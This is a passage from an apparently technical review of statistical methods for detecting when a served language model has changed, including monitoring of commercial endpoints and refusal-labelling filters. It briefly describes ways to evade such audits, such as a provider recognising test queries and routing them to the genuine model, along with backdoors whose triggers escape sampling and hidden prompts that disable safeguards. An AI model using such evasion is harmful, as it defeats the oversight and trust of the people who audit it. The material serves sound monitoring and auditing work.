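Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used this statistic to look for ideological steering. They took the method from Levin and colleagues, who designed it to test whether a chatbot was running on a copied system prompt (the hidden instructions that a provider places before the user's messages). Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five general questions for each topic, then compared a model's answers under a neutral system prompt with its answers under a biased one. In one experiment, the biased prompt gave the model a religious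 identity. In another, it described a believer in a particular conspiracy theory and told the model to show those values only indirectly. The questions in that experiment were about politics in general. A third experiment used xAI's long published system prompt for Grok 4 and a version rewritten from a conservative Christian viewpoint.

Across all 650 comparisons, the test missed 10 of the 454 biased prompts (2.2%) and flagged 5 of the 196 unaltered ones (2.6%). Nine of the ten misses were in the religious experiment, although its biased prompts were openly religious and the task looked easier. These error rates are low, but a system prompt can affect every answer the model gives, and a change that appears in only a few answers is much harder to detect this way.

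An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If half of a model's answers become more strident and the other half become milder, the average embedding may stay the same. This can also happen when answers to different prompts move in opposite directions, because the formula averages over all prompts.

Rauba and colleagues avoid some of this by looking at the spread of the answers. They compute the cosine similarity of every pair of reference answers, which shows how much the reference model varies, and then the similarity of every reference answer to every answer from the other side. With 20 answers per side, this gives 190 similarities in the first collection and 400 in the second. Calling the two distributions P₀ and P₁, they measure the gap between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

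$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_0,P_1)=\tfrac12 D(P_0\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(P_1\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P_0+P_1)$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The result is zero when P₀ and P₁ are the same and has a fixed maximum, so results for different prompts are on a common scale.

Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question, adding an instruction to act in a certain role. For GPT-4, none of four medical roles produced a significant difference, as they expected. Of four roles that should have changed the answers, "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a referee for a machine-learning conference) did so significantly, but "child" and "robot from the future" did not. When they held the prompt fixed and compared several other models with GPT-4, only two gave significantly different answers. The rest probably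 differed from GPT-4 too, but the samples were probably too small to show it. Rauba and colleagues themselves tie the result to the number of samples they used.

Both statistics depend on an encoder, so a reversal that barely changes an embedding will barely change them. Rauba and colleagues also found that p-values and effect sizes varied with the encoder. Word-overlap measures are an alternative, but in their tests these reacted strongly to small changes in wording.

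### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares how alike answers are within each version with how alike they are across versions. In the form that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use in *Model Equality Testing*, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

In this formula, x and x′ are two independent answers from the reference model to a prompt, y and y′ are two from the changed model, and 𝔼 is an average over many draws. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are.

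For an agent that can respond to a request with either a search tool or a calculator, the kernel k can be 1 if two choices match and 0 if they do not. If the reference model picks the search tool 90% of the time and the changed model 70%, two choices by the reference model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two by the changed model with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The MMD is then 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, which equals the sum of the squared differences between the two models' choice frequencies. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this kernel to audit providers of agents through their tool choices. The kernel needs no encoder, and with enough samples the test can detect any difference in how often a model picks each tool.

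Exact matching fails for longer texts because two sampled answers are almost never identical. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so even a short answer is one of a huge number of possible sequences. Gao and colleagues instead use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "The drug is safe today" and "The drug was safe today" match at four of five positions. This kernel cannot distinguish every pair of distributions, but it detected changes from fewer samples than the kernels that can.

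For their main simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, sampling ten 50-token continuations per passage, so each test compared 250 continuations per version. They applied the test to five Llama and Mistral models after quantizing them or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets the provider identify its own text. At the 5% significance level, the median power was 77.4%, so the test missed a typical alteration about 23% of the time. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which changes a model very little.

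The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training on one subject had changed the model's answers on another. Gao and colleagues also compared 13 models with one another, using characters rather than tokens because different models divide text into different tokens. The test had 100% power to detect swaps between model families, but only 76% power to distinguish Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B, even though Cacioli found large changes in both directions between those two generations on exam questions.

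Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They set the significance level at 1%, accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it. Even under these lenient rules, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every model and every set of prompts. The distance between its Llama 3 8B and Meta's published weights was 0.03 on the Wikipedia task, about the same as that between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

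A dishonest provider could learn to recognise test queries and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test whose queries have no recognisable pattern, but the auditor has to run an authentic copy of the model locally, which is impossible for closed models.

### Energy distance and the monitoring of live endpoints

Energy distance follows the same logic with distances instead of similarities:

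$$E(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

X and X′ are embeddings of two independent answers from one version, and Y and Y′ are embeddings of two independent answers from the other. In the example with eight numbers, the average distance is 0.3625 across versions and about 0.217 within each version. The energy distance is 2 × 0.3625 − 0.217 − 0.217, or about 0.29. It is zero for two identical distributions, although an estimate from a small sample can fall slightly below zero by chance.

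Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system called Stability Monitor that uses energy distance. They say they chose it over the closely related MMD because it is easier to interpret and has no parameters to set. The system sends an endpoint 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts, with several requests per prompt, and embeds only the first token of each answer. The resulting vectors are the endpoint's fingerprint, which usually takes less than ten minutes to produce. To compare two fingerprints, the system computes the energy distance for each prompt, adds up the distances, and obtains a p-value by reshuffling the vectors within each prompt.

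The developers tested Stability Monitor on a local server. After it had taken a few hourly fingerprints, they changed the model without adjusting the monitor.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5-14B from 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
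| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Leshin and colleagues report no false alarms before or after these changes, which is encouraging, but a few short runs cannot establish a low false-positive rate. The small temperature change took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect, so a monitor that flags large changes immediately may still take a long time to detect subtle ones.

On live endpoints, the monitor compared providers of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra triggered a change event, while Moonshot's own endpoint remained stable. In December the monitor flagged an endpoint at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Parasail's confirmation shows that the flag had a real cause, but not whether the answers became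 better or worse. DeepInfra's results are harder to interpret, because a provider that spreads requests over different machines may produce constantly varying outputs without changing the model.

Using only first tokens keeps the cost low, but the monitor will miss a change that appears only later in an answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies a permutation test to the first token's probabilities, which is an even cheaper way to detect that something has changed.

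### Checking repeatedly without accumulating false alarms

A daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days, even if the model never changes and the daily results are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 30 tests would use a level of about 0.17%. A company using it has to decide in advance how many tests it will run, and each test needs more samples to reach the same power. Adding data to a single test and checking again after every batch causes a similar problem, because each check is another chance to get a small p-value by luck.

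*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called testing by betting to check whether two versions of a model behave differently. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the versions differ. If the bets keep succeeding, the wealth grows, and its size measures the evidence for a change.

For each prompt, a scoring function gives the reference model's answer a score b and the changed model's answer a score b′, both between 0 and 1. The score might be the toxicity of the text. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, converts these scores into a bet. After each batch, the test multiplies the wealth by the betting score

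$$S_t=\prod_{i}\frac{1+\phi(b_i)-\phi(b_i')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The product runs over the prompts in the batch. The outputs of φ stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth cannot become negative. A company that wants to detect any change at all sets the tolerance parameter ε to zero, which makes the denominator 1.

Suppose the learned function φ assigns 0.1 to harmless answers and −0.1 to toxic ones. If the reference answer is harmless and the new one toxic, the wealth is multiplied by 1.2. In the reverse case, it is multiplied by 0.8. If the model is unchanged, both cases are equally likely and the average factor is 1, so the bettor has no advantage. If the changed model gives the toxic answer on 60% of the prompts where exactly one answer is toxic, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 150 such prompts.

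The test signals a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the significance level, so the threshold at the 5% level is 20. If the model hasn't changed, a bettor's expected wealth never exceeds 1, whatever the betting strategy. A bettor who stops on reaching 20 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, because a higher chance would push the expected wealth above 1. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole run of bets. The company can check after every batch and stop at any time or continue indefinitely, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

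Stability Monitor uses the same theory. It combines the p-values of successive fingerprints into a running measure of evidence and resets its baseline when it flags a change.

A positive ε makes the test ignore small differences. Richter and colleagues measure the difference between two score distributions by the largest average gap that any network of the permitted kind could find,

$$D=\sup_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(b)-\phi(b')]$$

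If D is no larger than ε, the average factor per prompt is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. Dividing by e^ε slightly reduces the bettor's money on every bet, and only a difference larger than ε can make up for that loss.

### The toxicity and translation experiments

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They compared every checkpoint with its original on prompts designed to elicit toxic text, and scored the answers with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. With ε at zero and up to 2,000 samples per test, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer samples to detect more heavily altered checkpoints.

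A null test on each original model, repeated 24 times, measured false alarms using different random seeds and up to 4,000 samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a conventional alternative, was also run after each batch of 25.

| Unchanged model | False alarms, betting test | False alarms, repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 8.3% |

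In 24 runs, a rate of 4.2% is one false alarm and 8.3% is two. The table agrees with the theory, but these counts are so small that it would be weak evidence on its own.

To test audits that allow a tolerance, Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 further on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing descriptions of code. All five versions became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a Llama model that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less. The tolerance ε was first set to 0.0038, the estimated distance between the original model and itself under different sampling settings. At that setting, the test detected all five versions in every one of 24 runs of 4,000 samples. It detected changes less often as ε approached each version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, the test gave 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two of the tolerance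 settings. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give three or more about 12% of the time, so this result does not contradict the guarantee.

The translation experiments show how much the result depends on ε. A developer might tolerate any change no larger than the effect of adding a few examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, this effect was small, so ε was about 0.007. With this ε, the test distinguished Llama from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. The average BLEU score, which measures agreement with human translations, was 0.17 for Llama and 0.30 for Aya.

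The same rule gave an ε of 0.06 for the larger Llama 3 70B, because adding examples had a much bigger effect on that model. Aya-23-35B's average score was 55% higher than Llama's (0.123 against 0.079), yet the test detected no difference in ten runs of up to 600 samples. The test worked as designed, but the rule, though it sounded reasonable, had set the tolerance too high for the test to detect a large change in quality.

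Choosing ε is also difficult because the estimated distance depends on how much data the network has seen. For two of the toxic checkpoints, the estimate kept rising until Richter and colleagues had used the entire dataset. A company should therefore estimate its tolerance with about as many samples as it will use in the test.

### Why rare changes escape

When only a few answers change, the unchanged ones dilute the difference. Suppose a score has the same average and a standard deviation of 1 in both versions, except that in the changed model a share p of answers moves up by 2. The overall average then rises by only 2p. Under the usual normal approximation, the number of answers needed per version for 80% power at the 5% level is

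$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(2p)^2}\approx\frac{3.9}{p^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a change that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many answers, because p is squared.

| Share of answers that moved | Rise in the average, in standard deviations | Answers needed per version | Moved answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
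| 10% | 0.20 | 390 | 39 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 1,570 | 78 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 39,000 | 390 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 157,000 | 780 |

These figures assume equal spread in both versions. Changing only some of the answers also increases the spread, so the test needs about 460 answers per version when 10% change and about 40,000 when 1% change. A company that collected 390 answers per version, expecting one in ten to change, would detect a change in one in a hundred only about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% rate at which the test flags an unchanged model. In the earlier example, where 500 of 100,000 answers changed, even testing every prompt would not give 80% power.

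A small change is hard to detect when it is averaged with unchanged answers, and easier if the company can test the affected answers separately from the rest. Suppose the 1% consists of every answer to one prompt in a hundred. Testing each prompt separately, with a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, would take roughly ten answers per prompt, or 1,000 per version instead of 39,000. The approximation is rough for such small groups, but the saving is large. Even fewer answers are needed if a reader can recognise the new kind. If 1% of a model's answers contain something the reference model never writes, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, which is enough for that reader to detect the change.

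If no prompt contains a planted backdoor's trigger phrase, drawing more samples does not help detect the backdoor, because the probability p of sampling the changed behaviour is zero. Richter and colleagues state that their test is not designed for such isolated changes.

### What a significant result leaves open

A small p-value is evidence that two distributions differ, but the difference may be trivial. With enough samples, a test sensitive to every kind of difference will detect even the slightest one. Kröger and Barkett note that, in the work of Levin and colleagues, typing errors in a system prompt produced a detectable shift, although such errors are unlikely to change a model's views on anything important.

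Reporting the size of the difference along with the p-value helps only partly. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between pairs of endpoints accounted for only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy on programming problems. In several pairs, both models solved fewer than 10% of the problems but failed in different ways. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code while another produced nonsense, so the MMD between them was large even though their accuracy was similar.

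A test on scores for a single behaviour, such as the one by Richter and colleagues, narrows down what changed but does not show the direction of the change, because φ can learn to bet on either an increase or a decrease. In the translation experiment, the test flagged a model that translated better. The score may also respond to something other than the behaviour it is meant to measure. If a toxicity classifier reacts to slang, for example, the test could flag a model that only became more casual.

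It is just as easy to read too much into a non-significant result. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official models' answers on two benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test would not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A service may also pass because the sample was too small, so a company should report the power of its test for the smallest change it cares about.

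After a test flags a change, someone still has to read answers to find out what changed, and some statistics make it easier to choose which ones. Stability Monitor adds up a distance for each prompt, so the reader can start with the prompts that have the largest distances. A cosine between two overall averages doesn't identify which prompts changed most unless the company recomputes it for each prompt.

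## Token-level signals that the served model has changed

Tests on whole sets of answers can need hundreds of requests per check, which becomes expensive when a company checks a model every hour. Some screens reduce the cost by reading only the first token of each answer, or the probabilities from which that token is sampled. They suit a company that uses a model through someone else's API and wants to know whether the provider has changed it. A company that has retrained its own model already knows that the weights differ, but it could use the same signals to confirm that its servers are running the version it tested.

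### Log-probabilities

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score, the logit z. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 50% becomes −0.69 and one of 1% becomes −4.6. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, returned them.

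A token's log-probability contains much more information than the token itself. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%. A company that counts how often the token appears would need about 39,000 answers per version to detect the change with 80% power at the 5% level. The same update raises the log-probability by 0.02. If repeated readings of the log-probability have a standard deviation of 0.01, about four readings per version are enough.

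Log-probabilities vary between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature zero. When GPT-4.1 received the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, its log-probabilities fluctuated around stable averages. A monitor therefore has to compare averages rather than single values.

### Tracking the first token

Log-probability tracking works as follows.

1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output with the top log-probabilities. Repeat this N times in each of two periods.
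2. List every token that appears in any reading. Where a token is missing from a reading, fill in the lowest log-probability in that reading, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period.
4. Compute the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages,

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where m is the number of tokens on the list.

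5. Obtain a p-value by reshuffling the readings between the two periods.

If three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 in the first period and −0.6, −1.4 and −2.8 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.17.

The prompt does not have to relate to the change, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model. Among 16 prompts of different lengths, the longest gave an AUROC only about 0.01 higher than the shortest.

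The developers tested the method on TinyChange, a benchmark they built by making small changes to known models. It contains 58 variants of each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some variants have random noise added to their weights or a fraction of their weights removed. Others were fine-tuned on real conversations for between 1 and 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Each test compared ten readings per prompt from the original model with ten from the variant.

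| Method | Average AUROC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMD test of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest difference between them is cost. The dollar figures use GPT-4.1 prices and cover one answer per prompt per hour. At that rate, collecting ten readings after a change takes ten hours.

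Log-probability tracking also detected smaller changes than the alternatives. It reached an AUROC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights had been removed, whereas the MMD test reached that level only when half had been removed. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, was hard for all three methods to detect. For one of the models, LoRA moved the weights 250 to 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of steps.

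### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The developers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. This added up to about 43 years of observation, or 375,000 hourly comparisons. They did not use the ordinary 5% significance level because it would have produced roughly 19,000 false alarms even if no model had changed.

Instead, they computed S each hour between two adjacent windows of 24 readings. They declared a change only when S was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities shifted by a geometric average factor of about 2.7, so this rule is far stricter than the laboratory test. A single step of fine-tuning would probably not trigger it.

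The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models. There was no ground truth to check the flags against, so the rule's precision and the number of changes it missed are unknown. When the developers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one flagged change looks harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer (the software that converts between text and tokens).

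Providers can also make this kind of monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, but not for requests to its own API.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these endpoints called B3IT, which requires only the output token. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely.

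At temperature T, the software divides every logit by T before applying the softmax. If only two tokens compete and their logits differ by g, the leading token has probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

At T = 0.01, two exactly tied tokens (g = 0) each appear half the time. If a small change in the weights moves g to 0.05, the leading token appears 99.3% of the time, which a few samples can reveal. On an ordinary prompt with g = 1, the same shift has no visible effect because the leading token already appears practically every time.

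Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the movement of the output probabilities and the noise comes from random sampling. For two competing tokens, their formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

where d is the rate at which the gap g moves as the weights change. At an exact tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T² does, and the ratio falls to zero. A small change is therefore either very easy or almost impossible to detect at low temperature, depending on the prompt.

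Rounding and the run-to-run variation of busy servers produce many exact ties between logits, which should almost never occur if logits can take any value. B3IT finds these ties by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that give more than one answer. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference.

The simplest detection rule flags a change when a token appears in the new samples but not in the reference, or the other way round. With only three new samples per prompt, this rule gives too many false alarms. If two tokens each have a 50% chance of being sampled, all three samples will match in 25% of checks, and the rule will flag a change even though the model is the same. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies,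 and averaged it over five prompts. For a prompt with two equally likely tokens, the distance is 0.5 if all three new samples match. An unchanged model would produce that result on all five such prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an average AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. At the same cost, a temperature-zero version of the MMD test reached 0.61. The MMD test needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, hence the claim that B3IT is about 30 times cheaper.

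The $2.20 pays for a complete test of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for log-probability tracking pays for one request an hour, so the two are not directly comparable. Ten log-probability requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which makes the two methods much closer in price than the published figures make them appear.

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts. The figure rose to 78% when they tried 2,000 prompts and included models that can only answer after some reasoning. The search might fail on a server that uses batch-invariant routines, since these are meant to give the same answer every time at temperature zero. Border inputs found on one model are almost useless for another, so a company has to search again after a model is replaced.

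In a separate trial, daily B3IT checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days showed lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of them, a switch from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. This is better evidence than an unconfirmed flag, but replacing the whole model is a large change, so the case does not show that B3IT can detect a slight adjustment on a live service.

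### Ranking answers against a trusted copy

A user who has an authentic copy of the model can instead compare its answers with the API's. The rank-based uniformity test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* does this with 100 ordinary prompts, taking one answer per prompt from the API and 100 from the local copy. It uses up to 30 tokens of each answer rather than one.

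The program uses the local copy of the model to score every answer. It finds each token's position in the local model's ranking of possible next tokens, takes the logarithm of that position, and averages the logarithms over the answer. A high score means the answer contains tokens that are unlikely under the local model. The program then compares the API answer's score with the scores of the 100 local answers. If it is higher than 37 of them and ties with none, the API answer's rank is 0.37.

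If both models are the same, the API answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so about ten of the 100 ranks should lie in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from this even spread. With the n ranks sorted from lowest to highest, its statistic is

$$\omega^2=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

where r_k is the k-th lowest rank and (k − 0.5)/n is where that rank would lie if the spread were perfectly even.

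The developers considered a hypothetical provider that sends anywhere from none to all of its requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over that range. Average power was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards, and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit quantization. For 8-bit quantization of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 0.05, no better than the 5% false-positive rate.

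### A changed model and changed behaviour

The rank-based test flagged both models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and models fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers, and its alarm does not distinguish between them. Log-probability tracking is even less specific, because it does not distinguish new weights from new hardware or serving software. Its developers consider this acceptable, since any systematic change in outputs can make research harder to reproduce. But a company worried about harmful advice would have to spend time investigating harmless hardware swaps.

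A less sensitive test can avoid some of these alarms. When the same models ran on two types of GPU, the rank-based test flagged a difference in only 6% to 9% of trials. But it missed most 8-bit quantization, which can matter to users.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, measured how often harmless-looking settings raise an alarm. Their test asks a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts, and compares how often it picks each option. When the test only had to detect whether a reseller had substituted a different model, more than 99.5% of its decisions on four models were correct. The researchers then kept each model the same and changed its settings in up to 26 ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under each minor change, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash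 failed at least 99% of audits under each of four moderate changes, including an instruction to answer in lowercase.

These flags correctly show that the service differs from the reference, but they are false positives if the monitor is meant to detect a substituted model. The error rate therefore depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose a company runs 1,000 daily checks on models it rents. The provider changed something before 20 of them, and two of those changes affected answers in a way that matters to the company. The monitor flags all 20, along with 5 of the 980 checks where nothing changed.

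| Question | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model or its serving change? | 5 / 980, or 0.5% | 20 / 25, or 80% |
| Did behaviour change in a way that matters? | 23 / 998, or 2.3% | 2 / 25, or 8% |

Making the monitor more sensitive to tiny weight changes could lower the second precision further, because most of the extra flags might be for harmless updates. Benchmarks such as TinyChange measure only performance on the first question.

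The monitor also misses different changes than tests that have to provoke the behaviour do, and it may catch some that they miss. Training that plants a backdoor could shift the log-probabilities after "x" even if no prompt contains the trigger phrase. However, TinyChange contains no backdoors, so it can't confirm this, and LoRA training might leave too small a trace to detect.

A monitor can also miss a serious change in behaviour because its own requests are unaffected. In 2025 Grok had three incidents in which altered system prompts reached users of the social network X. A monitor sending "x" to xAI's API would probably have detected nothing if the API did not use those prompts. Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to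 Claude Sonnet 4. If a monitor's requests were affected at the same rate, its average log-probabilities would shift by only about a sixth as much as if every request were affected.

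## Labelling outputs with rules, classifiers and LLM judges

A program can label every output, for example as "refused" or "complied", and flag each prompt whose label differs between the reference model and the changed model. Such a difference, called a label flip, gives the reviewer a specific claim to check, such as that the model now refuses a question it used to answer. Embedding distances and log-probabilities can show that the outputs have changed, but not that they have changed in this way. If the labels are correct, a change in wording alone does not cause a flip.

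Comparing labels prompt by prompt also finds changes that don't affect the totals. If both versions refuse 100 of 1,000 prompts but only 60 of those prompts are the same, the refusal rate is the same even though 80 labels have changed. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, simulated this with multiple-choice questions about social groups, where a model can decline to answer by choosing "unknown". After the simulation moved 5% of a small model's refusals to other questions, the total refusal rate signalled a change in 10% of repetitions, while a measure computed question by question did so in 95%.

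### Phrase rules

The simplest way to assign labels is to search for stock phrases. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) converts each response to lower case and counts it as a refusal if it begins with a phrase such as "i cannot", "i apologize" or "no,". *Think Before Refusal* (2025) searches the whole response, and its list includes "I don't", which also appears in many ordinary answers. People therefore check the results.

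Phrase rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same text the same label. But they can mislabel a response when a model apologises and then answers, or refuses in words that are not on the rule's list. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a rule for opening phrases with labels on which two LLM judges from different model families agreed. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% under the rule but 20.9% under the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 refuses more conversationally, and its rate was 7.0% under the rule and 11.5% under the judges. A company that replaced GPT-5 mini with Opus 5 would therefore see the refusal rate fall by 25.8 percentage points under the rule but only 9.4 points under the judges.

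A rule that searches for refusal phrases can miss refusals because of their punctuation. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models what to do in situations such as housing assistance for American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 91 times, but the original search pattern found only 71 of these refusals. The other 20, all about North Koreans, contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the pattern matched only a straight one. As a result, Llama appeared to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones, when the true ratio was 1.76. If an update changed only a model's apostrophes, a filter like this could make many of its refusals seem to disappear.

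### Two audits of refusal filters

Hand audits show that similar refusal filters can differ widely in how many of the responses they flag are real refusals. Kashif and colleagues asked models how they would feel about situations such as renting someone a room, then searched the responses for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able". Of the 67 responses flagged, 63 were real refusals. Rath used a refusal filter on four collections of training answers to general instructions, and only 57 of its 324 hits were refusals.

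| | Kashif and colleagues | Rath |
|---|---|---|
| Texts searched | Answers to sensitive questions | Training answers to general instructions |
| Number of texts | 360 | 207,040 |
| Flagged | 67 | 324 |
| Real refusals among them | 63 | 57 |
| Precision | 94% | 17.6% |
| Non-refusals wrongly flagged | 1.3% | 0.13% |

If neither filter missed many refusals, the last row shows that Rath's filter was about a tenth as likely as the first audit's to flag a harmless text, even though most of its flags were false. Its precision was lower mainly because refusals were much rarer in Rath's collections. Llama refused more than half of its prompts in the first audit, so 17.5% of all the responses were refusals. In Rath's collections, the filter found about one real refusal in 3,600 texts. With the first audit's false-positive rate, it would have produced about 2,800 false flags there, for a precision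 of 2%.

The position of the phrase explains the errors in the first audit. All 54 responses that began with a refusal phrase were refusals, but 4 of the 13 in which the phrase came later were long, substantive answers that happened to contain it. Position explains less of Rath's result, because Rath calls the hits "opener" refusals, which suggests that the phrases were already near the start. Just over half of the false hits were responses that hedged before answering. The rest were mostly quoted dialogue, role-play and phrases that belonged to the content. "I'm sorry, I can't" at the start of a chatbot's answer to a sensitive question is strong evidence of a refusal, but the same words may open a letter or scene the user asked for.

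The recall measured in an audit also depends on the mix of texts. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports a precision of 1.0 and an average recall of 0.985 for a keyword filter for refusals, based on 504 responses, half of which the filter had flagged and half of which it had passed. The two reviewers found 3 and 2 missed refusals, or about 1% of the passed responses. At that rate, a filter that correctly flagged 100 of 10,000 outputs would miss another 99 refusals among the remaining 9,900, so its recall would be about 50%.

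### Classifiers and LLM judges

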